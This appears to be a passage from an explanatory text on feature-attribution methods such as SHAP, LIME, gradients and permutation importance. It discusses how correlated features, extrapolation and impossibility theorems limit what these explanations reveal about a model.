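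On a scale from 0, for no preference, to 1, the plain gradient scored 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, mostly because it kept picking the start of the text, while LIME scored 0.07. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT, the newer model, tended to show weaker preferences for position than BERT but stronger ones for particular tokens.

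A second test used real sentences, which the models classified almost perfectly by whether they described a cause and its effect. Each input consisted of three sentences of the same kind, and the data included all six orders, so no position should have had an advantage. The position preferences were smaller in this test. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts that described no cause.

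Kamp and colleagues argue that at least some of the preference must come from the methods, since different methods applied to the same model produced different preferences. This doesn't quite follow, because the methods measure different things, and a network trained on random labels may still respond more sharply to its first token than to the others. In that case, a gradient that points to the first token is accurate. The experiment does show that a user who reads the top token as "the word that decided the label" will be misled, because no word in the random texts could have indicated the label. Two common faithfulness tests measure how the prediction changes when the top token, or everything around it, is removed. They gave scores near zero for all six methods and did not flag the plain gradient.

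The study also bears on whether users should trust the majority when methods conflict. In the random texts, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and data set. The same was true of preferences among tokens in four of the six. The real sentences showed a similar but weaker pattern. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that a method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be unreliable.

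This is a sensible reason to look more closely at the outlier, but a vote can't settle what an explanation means. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* notes that agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful. For the lender's applicant, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input all give x2 a negative number. Only the plain gradient gives it a positive number, and only that sign shows that she should raise x2.

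## When does a correctly computed description still mislead?

Unlike the lender's model, real models make errors and use features that depend on one another, so a description can be right about a model and still lead its reader to a false conclusion. Molnar and colleagues list the ways this happens and simulate most of them. These include the hidden interactions that flattened the lender's PDPs, but several other pitfalls come from the data and from how well the model fits it.

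### Models that have not learned the real pattern

In one simulation, Molnar and colleagues drew three features at random and generated the outcome from the formula Y = X1² + X2 − 5·X1·X2 plus noise, so the third feature had no effect. They fitted three models and compared each one's PDPs with the true curves. A linear regression had a high error on both training and test data, and its PDPs were straight lines. A random forest had a low error on the training data but a much higher one on the test data, because it had fitted some of the noise. Its PDPs were jagged, especially at the ends of each feature's range. A support vector machine, which here fitted smooth curves, had a low error on both training and test data, and its PDPs were closest to the true curves.

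All these plots described their models correctly. An engineer trying to find out what was wrong with the forest would have learned something from the jagged curves. But two of the three models would have misled someone who wanted to know how X1 relates to Y.

The remedy is to measure the error on data the model has not seen, and on further held-out data if the developers used the first set to choose the model's settings. A low test error then shows that the model has learned something real. It may still have missed a good deal, and it is hard to tell how much because in most real problems nobody knows the lowest error any model could achieve.

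### Patterns that arise by chance

In another simulation, the outcome was the sum of nine features plus noise, and a tenth feature, X1, had no effect. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 observations and drew the PDP for X1. A single curve doesn't show how much of its shape is due to chance, so they drew it ten times for the same forest, using a different sample of 100 observations each time, and then for ten forests trained on fresh data. The curves varied in both cases.

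The first kind of variation comes from averaging over a limited sample, and analysts can estimate it by recomputing the PDP or PFI with other samples or shuffles. The second kind comes from training, so estimating it requires retraining the model several times. A researcher who wants to know whether X1 is related to the outcome has to account for this second kind, but a regulator checking a model already in use can ignore it because the decisions come from that particular model. Molnar and colleagues point out that the available tests and confidence intervals for PFI treat the model as fixed, so they cover only the first kind.

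Chance also produces false findings when analysts test many features at once. Suppose someone tests the importance of 50 features, none of which matters, at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one feature comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Molnar and colleagues simulated this with an outcome that depended on two features, then added up to 998 features of pure noise. A significance test for PFI flagged both real features every time, but it also flagged considerably more noise features as more were added. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for 50 features. With this correction, the number of false findings rose only modestly. The correction also makes it easier to miss features that matter, but according to Molnar and colleagues, most people who run such tests on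 models do not correct for the number of tests.

### Two copies of the same feature

Correlated features cause trouble even when the model is accurate and the analyst has plenty of data. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, both 1 for half of the people in the data and both −1 for the rest. They might be the same fact copied from two registers. Suppose also that the outcome equals this shared value. Then the following models never make an error:

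- Model A: x1
- Model B: (x1 + x2)/2
- Model C: 3·x1 − 2·x2

All three predict 1 when both features are 1, and −1 when both are −1. We cannot distinguish them using test data from the same population, but several of their descriptions differ widely.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction at (1, −1), which never occurs | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SHAP values at (1, 1), features mixed independently | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3, −2 |
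| SHAP values at (1, 1), realistic combinations only | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| PFI of x1, squared error | 2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Importance of x1 given x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PFI of x1 and x2 shuffled together | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The usual SHAP calculation fills in a hidden feature with values from the data, regardless of the revealed features' values. For a linear model, each SHAP value is then the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The averages here are 0, so the SHAP values at (1, 1) are the coefficients.

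As in the lender's data, shuffling x1 flips it for about half of the people. In model C, each flip moves the prediction by 6, which gives a squared error of 36, so the average squared error is about 18. Ignoring both features and always predicting 0 would give an average squared error of only 1.

Both calculations feed the models the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which nobody in the data has. Training did not constrain the models' outputs for these inputs, and nothing in the data shows which model is right.

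If x1 may only take values that occur together with the person's x2, it cannot change, so its importance given x2 is 0 in every model, and likewise for x2 given x1. An analyst who concluded from these zeros that neither feature matters, and dropped both, would lose all the available information. SHAP values restricted to realistic combinations instead split the credit equally. The feature added first reveals the shared value and moves the expected prediction from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each feature half.

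Shuffling the two columns together, so that every pair stays intact, gives a score of 2 for all three models and creates no impossible inputs. Molnar and colleagues recommend such grouped scores where features fall into natural groups. They cite a study of smartphone use and personality in which researchers grouped 1,821 features into categories such as app use and music. A grouped score doesn't show how much a model relies on each feature in the group, which is the only way models A, B and C differ.

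### What models do where there are no data

Permutation feature importance (PFI) tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated features. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) attributes this to extrapolation. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column forces it to make predictions for pregnant men.

They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features. The first five each had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. PFI for random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. PFI for linear regression ranked the features correctly, because a straight line continues in the same direction outside the data. In a variant, larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

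A simpler simulation shows how a random forest goes wrong. The outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is closely correlated with x1. A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of training points that fall in the same region as the input, and hardly any training points have a low x1 and a high x2. For inputs like these, some trees therefore use the average from points where both are low, and others use the average from points where both are high. The forest's prediction for these inputs varies with x2, although x2 has no effect on the outcome, and shuffling x2 creates many such inputs. Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them, the predictions varied much more outside the data than within it.

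High test accuracy does not prevent any of this. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues compared three models of Boston house prices in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). The most accurate on test data, a linear regression that included products of feature pairs, explained about 92% of the variance. It valued one house at $6,000, against a market value of $8,800. For this house, the SHAP value of the local property tax rate was $448,000. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average, which is about −$16,500 here, so the other features' values must total roughly −$465,000. One of the predictions used in the calculation valued the house at about −$1 million. The random forest, another of the three models, was much less affected, probably because it averages past prices and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

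A model's behaviour on impossible inputs does not affect its accuracy, so a developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations look harmless.

Checking for correlation beforehand is sensible, but the usual correlation coefficient only detects straight-line relationships. Molnar and colleagues show two strongly dependent features whose correlation is close to zero, and recommend adding at least one test that can detect other kinds of dependence. In an example from *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025), the two features are the coordinates of a point on a circle. They are uncorrelated, but knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and shuffling scatters the points across the square around the circle.

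Foote and Krizanc propose a test that measures extrapolation directly. They add a random feature to the data, train a random forest and shuffle each feature in turn. They then measure how far the altered inputs are from the training points that the forest uses to make its predictions. If shuffling a feature moves inputs further away than shuffling the random one, its PFI is suspect. The test detected the extrapolation in the circle example. It fails when there are many features, because all distances then become similar. In genetics, a data set can have 12,600 features for 136 patients.

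Even a feature that is independent of all the others can cause extrapolation, because many PDP programs move the feature along an evenly spaced grid. If most incomes are modest and a few are very high, much of the grid will lie in the gaps between the very high ones. Molnar and colleagues advise using quantiles or values sampled from the data instead.

### Describing the model or describing the data

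Researchers have argued for years about whether avoiding impossible inputs makes descriptions better. They call methods that mix features independently "marginal" or "interventional", and methods that keep to realistic combinations "conditional" or "observational". Sarpong and Commey note that marginal and conditional SHAP values are guaranteed to agree only when all the features are independent.

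Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal methods. Their main example is essentially model A, which returns x1 and ignores x2. Conditional SHAP still gives x2 credit, which they consider plainly wrong. They think an explanation should show how a program's inputs affect its output, and anyone can enter x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 into a program, however the two are related in the world. To find out what an input does, one has to set it independently of the others, as in an experiment.

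The paper that introduced SHAP defined the values conditionally, and its software used the marginal calculation only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal calculation was itself the right one. They warned other researchers against trying to improve the software by estimating the conditional values more accurately.

Suppose a clerk mistypes an entry in one of the two registers. Models A and B still predict values between −1 and 1, but model C predicts 5 or −5. Model C's marginal SHAP values, 3 and −2, give an auditor some warning of this. Its conditional values, 0.5 and 0.5, give none, because they are the same as those for models A and B.

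Freiesleben and König object to marginal methods because they probe the model outside the data. Models disagree there even if they have learned from the same examples and do equally well on a test set, so their predictions are a poor basis for an explanation. Freiesleben and König accept that such probing can help with debugging or checking robustness. But they think that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves where there is some reason to rely on it, and that results become very hard to interpret once a method leaves the data.

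Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional methods depends on the goal. Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, which favours marginal methods. A biologist looking for genes that influence a disease isn't interested in a particular model and needs an explanation that is true to the data, which favours conditional methods.

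They tested both cases. For the first, they trained a model on data from an online lender to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like theirs a feature's marginal SHAP value equals the change in the score when that feature moves to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

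For the second case they took measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. An elastic net, a related model that tends to keep correlated features together, spread the credit across correlated genes without a conditional method. A biologist can therefore get some of the benefit of a conditional method by choosing a different model.

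An auditor may not always side with the loan applicant here, though I would usually expect it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it people's body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned importance to the index, because other features, such as waist circumference, carry much of the same information. An auditor could use this to check whether a model depends indirectly on a protected attribute that it never receives, though Chen and colleagues admit that simpler methods exist for this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers see crediting such indirect influence as a benefit, while others consider it a paradox.

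### What conditional methods cost

A conditional score can be stricter or looser than an ordinary one, depending on the method. Molnar and colleagues simulated a linear model that used two features, X2 and X3, although only X3 carried unique information about the outcome. Ordinary permutation feature importance (PFI) scored both as relevant. Conditional PFI, which shuffles a feature only among observations with similar values of the other features, scored only X3 as relevant. A conditional version of SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide up a model's accuracy, scored every feature in the data as relevant, including those the model did not use. Molnar and colleagues therefore warn against substituting conditional scores for ordinary ones.

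Conditional PFI also makes correlated features look less important than their weights suggest. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten features. When all the features are independent, x1 scores 0.17, the same as the others with a weight of 1. When x1's correlation with x2 is 0.9, it scores 0.03, less than the 0.04 of a feature with half its weight.

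Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this as serious as extrapolation. If someone later gains separate control over two features that used to move together, each will affect the prediction as much as its weight implies, even though its conditional score was near zero. They also show that when a linear model uses only one of two features with a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP gives the unused feature about half as much importance as the used one.

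Conditional methods also need more computation, because the analyst has to estimate how each feature depends on the others. Foote and Krizanc report that a common version of conditional PFI works well for up to about 500 observations but becomes too slow for large data sets. Hooker and Mentch instead propose removing or shuffling a feature and retraining the model, which avoids extrapolation but requires training a new model for every feature. On bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary PFI but quite unimportant after retraining.

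SHAP is even harder, because its conditional version needs a separate estimate for every subset of features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the difficulty of these estimates as a disadvantage. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from new tables of data. TabPFN gave better estimates than the best earlier methods in many cases, particularly when the model being explained was smooth.

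### Recent attempts to avoid the choice

Borgonovo and colleagues have made conditional shuffling more realistic. Their method converts each feature to a standard bell-shaped scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and converts the result back. The new values always stay within the range of the real ones. For the Boston regression, ordinary PFI ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220, and the new method reduced that score to 0.72. The method is guaranteed to reproduce the real distribution only if the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula.

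*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) finds that models rely less on irrelevant correlated features as the sample grows, which makes extrapolation less of a concern in theory. It still recommends conditional sampling in practice because real data sets are finite.

Zhu and Apley want to avoid both extrapolation and scores that are too low. Their method builds on accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which are made by changing a feature only in small steps, starting from real data points, and adding up the resulting changes in the prediction. They add up these changes along many paths through the data and measure how much the totals vary. In their tests, the rankings were similar to those of PFI and SHAP when correlations were mild, and more reliable when correlations were strong. The method cannot help with models A, B and C, because even the smallest possible change to x1 alone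 produces an input that never occurs.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two importance scores built on ALE plots. One gave values and a ranking far from the correct conditional scores. The other gave x1 and x2 the same importance as the independent features of equal weight, as if the two were not correlated. The correct conditional scores for x1 and x2 are much lower, but equal importance is right by Zhu and Apley's standard, under which a feature's score in such a model should depend only on its own weight and spread. Foote and Krizanc also take a conditional score as the truth, judging ordinary PFI against conditional PFI. Such simulations can show how well a method estimates a chosen quantity, but which method performs best depends on the quantity chosen.

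*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the choice explicit by defining three targets before it compares any methods. Marginal importance is how much a feature improves predictions on its own, conditional importance is how much it improves them when all the other features are already in use, and Shapley importance is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For x1 in the duplicated data, with squared error, the three values are 1, 0 and 0.5. They depend on the best predictions the data allow, so they are the same whether the analyst has trained model A, B or C. "Marginal" has a different meaning in marginal SHAP, where it refers to mixing features independently.

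## Why can a short description not capture a complex model?

An explanation has to be short enough to read however complicated the model is, so even the right importance score for a question must leave something out. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a conflict between interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, and it is more complete if the person can use it to anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations.

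Developers can always explain a neural network completely by publishing every parameter and operation. But ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, so hardly anyone would learn much from the list. Some programs, such as DeepRED, instead convert a network into a decision tree. DeepRED's trees follow the network closely but can be very large, and pruning them makes them easier to read but less accurate.

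Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by how complete its descriptions are at each level of simplicity. They warn that people prefer simple descriptions, so a method tuned to please its users may become persuasive without becoming accurate. They consider it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand the description's limits.

A rough count shows how much an explanation has to leave out. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no features and returns a yes or a no. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible decision rules. If an explanation gives each feature a three-digit score, there are only 10⁶⁰ possible explanations, which is less than 2²⁰⁰. A typical explanation is therefore shared by a huge number of different rules.

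The count doesn't show that anything useful is lost, because rules that share an explanation might still give the same outputs in every case a reader cares about. Settling this requires knowing how much their outputs can differ.

### What a reader can rule out

Günther and colleagues turned this question into mathematics in a paper on tabular data, first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026. They measure an explanation by what its reader can rule out. The reader starts with some background knowledge, for example that the model is a decision tree. Call the set of all functions that fit this knowledge F. The reader then learns the model's prediction for one input, x0, and can discard every function that would have predicted something else:

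F_predict = all functions g in F with g(x0) = f(x0)

Next comes the explanation, and the reader discards every function that would have received a different one:

F_explain = all functions g in F_predict with the same explanation at x0 as f

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it excludes even one function, which is a very weak requirement. For example, a decision tree's predictions are constant within each region, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A reader who learns that the gradient at x0 is 0 can exclude only the trees with a split exactly at x0. Moving such a split slightly would give a tree that fits the explanation and makes the same predictions for everybody else, so the reader has learned nothing useful.

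The main definition therefore concerns predictions for other inputs, drawn at random. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, some function in F_predict makes predictions for these inputs that no function in F_explain can match. If it is uninformative, every combination of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test. If a bank explains a score by repeating it, the explanation is true of the model, but the applicant already knew it. But the test is easy to pass, because the reader only has to be able to rule out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood of x0, as long as new inputs sometimes fall there.

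### Straight lines and tiny wiggles

A model with one feature shows how much depends on the background knowledge. Suppose a reader knows that the model is a straight line and that it predicts 3 at x = 2. Infinitely many lines pass through that point. If the explanation adds that the slope there is 0.5, only one remains:

f(x) = 0.5·x + 2

The reader can now calculate every other prediction, such as 7 at x = 10. For a straight line, the gradient fully describes how the prediction changes with x.

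Now suppose the reader knows only that the model is a straight line with wiggles of up to a thousandth added. The following function also fits:

g(x) = −0.5·x + 4 + 0.001·sin(1000·(x − 2))

g predicts 3 at x = 2, and its slope there is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, as before. But at x = 10 it predicts about −1. On a chart, the wiggles would be invisible and g would look like a falling line, although its slope at x = 2 is positive.

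Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is always uninformative for such functions. Suppose a function makes the right prediction at x0. Any random sample of other inputs will leave a small gap around x0, because none of them will lie exactly there. Inside that gap, one can bend the function to the required slope and join it smoothly to the rest without changing its predictions for the sample.

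The same argument works for all differentiable functions and for all polynomials. Limiting how steep the function can be does not help, because the slope can still change abruptly. The slope of g, for instance, never leaves the range from −1.5 to 0.5. What helps is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it changes by at most β per unit, then at a distance d from x0

f(x0 + d) = f(x0) + slope·d, give or take (β/2)·d²

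With a slope of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the prediction at x = 4 must lie between 3.8 and 4.2. The reader can then exclude g, whose slope changes by up to 1,000 per unit.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP looks more promising than the gradient because it uses predictions from all over the data. For the lender with eight possible applicants, the refused applicant's score was −1 and her SHAP values also add up to −1, so the average score must be 0. A reader can therefore rule out every function with a different average.

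This no longer works if the features are continuous and the model can be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values at x0 depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. Randomly drawn people will almost never share an exact value with the applicant. The tree can therefore predict anything in a tiny box around each of them, and restore the average prediction in another box that contains none of them, without changing the SHAP values.

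The result also holds for models that add up one tree per feature. This is surprising because SHAP should work best on these models, where each SHAP value is the feature's contribution minus its average contribution.

A tree with a known maximum depth K has at most 2ᴷ end points, called leaves, each of which gives one prediction. Some samples require all the leaves, so none is left to correct the average, and SHAP becomes informative.

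Correlation between features can make SHAP uninformative even for very simple functions. Günther and colleagues prove this for the case where two features are always equal and the reader already knows the average prediction. Models A, B and C, discussed earlier, are an example because they make identical predictions but have different marginal SHAP values.

An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below $60,000 and age under 35", where most people who satisfy it get the same decision as the applicant. The share who do is the anchor's precision. At a precision of 100%, the anchor is informative for trees of any depth, because the reader knows the decision for everyone the rule covers. At 95%, it is uninformative, because for any sample of people, a deep enough tree could make all of them exceptions while keeping exceptions to 5% of everyone the rule covers.

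How informative a counterfactual explanation is depends on whether it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision. If it is, every input closer to the applicant gets the same decision she did, so the explanation is informative even for very complex models. But this information only covers changes too small to help her. If she learns that $14,000 in the account would be enough, she still can't infer that $15,000 would be.

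Search programs rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest input. Without that guarantee, the reader learns only the decision at one input, and a complex model could give any decision at nearby inputs. One remedy is to report the score as well. Suppose the bank approves scores above 0, the score at $14,000 is 0.2, and the bank guarantees that the score changes by at most 0.1 for every $1,000. Then $15,000 is certain to be enough if nothing else changes.

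| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor below 100% precision | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor at 100% precision | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual from a search | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
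| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of the same kind (for anchors, if the rules do not overlap), because each explanation constrains only a small part of the function. Analysts who average SHAP values over many people to understand a whole model therefore need a further assumption about the model.

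"Uninformative" is too strong a word for some of these results, though. If a person is picked at random from those covered by a 95% anchor, the model will give that person the same decision as the applicant with a probability of 95%, however complex the model is. The definition ignores this because it counts only what the reader can exclude with certainty. For any 100 people covered by the anchor, there is a tree that makes all of them exceptions, but if the tree is fixed before the people are drawn at random, the chance that all 100 are exceptions is 0.05¹⁰⁰. SHAP values also reveal the average prediction, which gives some information about the population. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to later research. Their results for gradients and for counterfactuals from a search are harder to avoid, because those explanations describe the model only at single points.

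### Attributions and random guessing

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They asked whether a reader can use feature attributions to answer a specific question about a model, such as whether slightly increasing one feature would raise the prediction.

Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, which is a different sense of the word from Gilpin's. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

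A small example shows how such methods fail. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an applicant has the value 0.5. Compare two models:

- Model f predicts x.
- Model g predicts 1 − x if x is 0 or more, and −0.5 otherwise.

Models f and g both predict 0.5 for the applicant and have an average prediction of 0, so the SHAP value is 0.5 for both. Raising x to 0.6 would raise f's prediction to 0.6 but lower g's to 0.4.

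A reader who sees only the SHAP value has to treat the two models alike. If he answers "an increase would help" with probability p, he is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if he ignored the explanation and tossed a coin.

The general argument likewise chooses how the function behaves near the applicant, then changes it elsewhere until the baseline gives the desired attribution. The argument requires a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily provide, and a baseline that depends on the model's behaviour outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse and to the detection of spurious features, which predict the outcome only because of an accident in the data.

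The theorem proves that these methods can fail, but not how often they do, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients sometimes did no better than random guessing, and in some cases the plain gradient did better. It helps explain this result that the gradient measures the local slope directly. The measurement is reliable only if the slope is fairly steady, and trained networks can be smooth enough for that, though this is not guaranteed.

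They propose deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the bank can enter several higher incomes and look at the predictions, which amounts to drawing an ICE curve. To check whether a decision holds for similar people, it can test a random sample of them. If the model decided differently for 5% of these people, a sample of 100 would have only a 0.6% chance of including none of that 5%. The applicant usually can't do this herself, because she has no access to the model.

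*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one good model relies more on x1 and another relies more on x2, a faithful ranking must reverse their order, so it is not stable. Averaging over many such models could make the ranking stable, but would tend to leave the two features tied and the ranking therefore incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

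### What the theorems leave open

All these impossibility results concern classes of functions, but a bank uses one particular model. Its network may well be smooth around a given applicant, in which case the gradient would lead her to the right conclusion. The theorems show that she can't know this from the gradient and the prediction alone. Like learning theorists, Günther and colleagues study classes because it is much easier to say what someone can learn about an unknown function than to define how complex a single function is.

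They also show that extra information can make up for a complex class. Along with the gradient, the bank could report a radius within which the gradient changes by no more than a stated amount per unit. In the one-feature example, it would report a slope of 0.5, a radius of 2 and a maximum change of 0.1 per unit. The reader could then narrow the prediction at x = 4 to between 3.8 and 4.2, as before, without knowing how smooth the model is elsewhere. Günther's group proposes explanation cards, which build on this idea.

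The gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while those of classifiers trained to resist small changes to the input are often easy for people to read. This fits reasonably well with the theory that gradients become more useful as models become smoother, though a readable picture is weak evidence that the gradient is informative.

The limits remain even when explanations are honest and well presented. The theorems assume that the bank calculates every explanation exactly and reports it truthfully, and a clearer chart cannot restore information that the explanation never contained. Developers could instead use only models simple enough to read. Researchers disagree about what to make of explanations that leave out this much of a more complex model.

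### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that explanations are statistics of functions. Average income reduces a long list of incomes to one number, and a SHAP explanation similarly reduces a function to a few numbers. A model's error rate and a measure of its fairness are also statistics in this sense. People don't expect an average to reproduce the list, but they need to know which questions they can use it to answer.

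Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. They give two ways to argue for such a connection. One is to show that several attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened with the definitions of what a computer can calculate. The other is to list the properties that any definition should have and prove that only one formula has them all.

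By this standard, counterfactuals have an interpretation, because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Anchors have one too. Feature attributions do not, in their view. They are supposed to show which features are important, but the methods disagree so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

Bordt and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Defenders of SHAP could cite a proof of the second kind, since only the Shapley formula has its four properties. But the proof assumes that someone has already decided what value to assign to each set of features, and marginal and conditional SHAP differ in how they assign that value.

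However, a clear interpretation is not enough. Günther's paper shows that imperfect anchors and counterfactuals from a search are uninformative for complex models.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, but scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If they misread a number with a precise definition, they will probably misread SHAP values too. Bordt and colleagues conclude that most explanations will mainly help experts, with counterfactuals as an exception. To assess fairness, they advise using an existing fairness measure instead of trying to infer fairness from attributions. They also doubt that benchmarks can give an explanation the interpretation it lacks. They say it would be absurd to run a contest between the mean and the median on some representative distributions to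 find out which one explains better.

The main opposing view is that a machine's explanation should resemble a person's, so that users can understand a model as they would a colleague who gives reasons. Bordt and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial. Their opponents can reply that rejected applicants want reasons, and that statistics meant for experts leave applicants dependent on someone else to interpret the decision. This dependence is a real problem, but explanations that only sound like reasons would not reduce it. Both sides agree that an explanation should start from a question people have.

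### Can an explanation method be wrong?

Freiesleben and König call it a misconception that explanation methods can be wrong. They argue that the methods "describe the formal aspects they describe", and that no simple explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a complex model. They are responding to papers that "tricked" SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals by changing a model slightly until the method gave the explanation the researchers wanted. Many people took these papers as a reason to distrust the methods, but a SHAP value for a manipulated model is still the correct SHAP value of that model.

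An exact calculation is never wrong about the value it is defined to compute, but software often estimates that value. LIME's explanations vary with the samples it draws, so at least some of them must differ from the value being estimated. A method can also fail at a stated purpose. If a company sells SHAP as a way to find out how to get a loan, customers can fairly complain that it gives wrong answers. Calling a method "never wrong" therefore tells readers little unless its purpose is stated. Without a stated purpose, the claim is open to Haufe's complaint about LIME, that whatever it highlights is correct by definition.

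Freiesleben and König would probably accept most of this, since they want every method to serve at least one purpose and would discard those that serve none. They also concede that successful manipulations show how hard explanations are to interpret. They advise combining methods that work at different levels, arguing that somebody may fool SHAP or LIME, but not every technique all the time. A counterfactual covers so little of a model that someone can manipulate it while leaving most of the model's behaviour unchanged, and a partial dependence plot covers so much that it can miss problems in the details.

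Günther's theorem about multiple explanations casts some doubt on this advice, because even a large number of explanations can leave a complex model unconstrained. But the theorem covers explanations of one kind, and Freiesleben and König recommend a mixture. In the lender example, a flat partial dependence plot and a high permutation importance together revealed the interaction, which neither would have revealed alone. Combining methods can expose some problems, though it can't guarantee that none remain.

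### Is the whole project paradoxical?

In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues argued that explaining opaque models to their users is self-contradictory. In the first of two paradoxes they describe, a deep explanation is faithful but too complicated for users, while a superficial one is easy to understand but inaccurate, so no explanation is both true and useful.

The second argument concerns the use of a simpler proxy model, M2, to explain an opaque model, M1. If M2 represents M1 completely and faithfully, then M1 is no longer opaque, and nobody needed a special field of research to explain it. If M2 is incomplete or unfaithful, people need a third model, M3, to explain how M2 relates to M1. If M3 is complete, the first problem returns, and if it is not, they need a fourth model, and so on forever. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox in set theory.

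The first half of the argument is weak because a proxy that made an opaque model fully understandable would achieve its builders' aim, which is not a contradiction. The second half assumes that people can't use an incomplete proxy until another model has explained what it leaves out, but often they only need to measure how much it leaves out. In the lender's example, LIME with equal weights accounted for one fifth of the variance in the scores, which is enough to show, without a third model, that the explanation misses most of what the model does. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that build no proxy, such as the gradient or permutation importance.

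As for the first paradox, Gilpin's curve has many points between "deep" and "superficial". A description can also be both simple and accurate if it covers only one property of a model, such as its error rate. Günther and colleagues, whose theorems are the strongest support for a pessimistic view, conclude that local explanations are neither wrong nor useless. They accept them as rough guides for exploring data and debugging code, but object to relying on them in high-risk decisions.

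Afroogh and colleagues might not disagree about debugging. They criticize only post-hoc explanations meant to give users justified trust in complex models, and they grant that the same tools can help developers. They have a good point about such explanations that doesn't depend on the paradox. An applicant who receives a proxy's explanation usually cannot tell how far the proxy departs from the model. They add that proxies tend to be least accurate near the line between approval and refusal, where people most need an explanation. A lender that reported only the average agreement between the proxy and the model would miss this, so it would have to measure agreement separately for borderline applicants.

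## Would a model simple enough to read avoid the problem?

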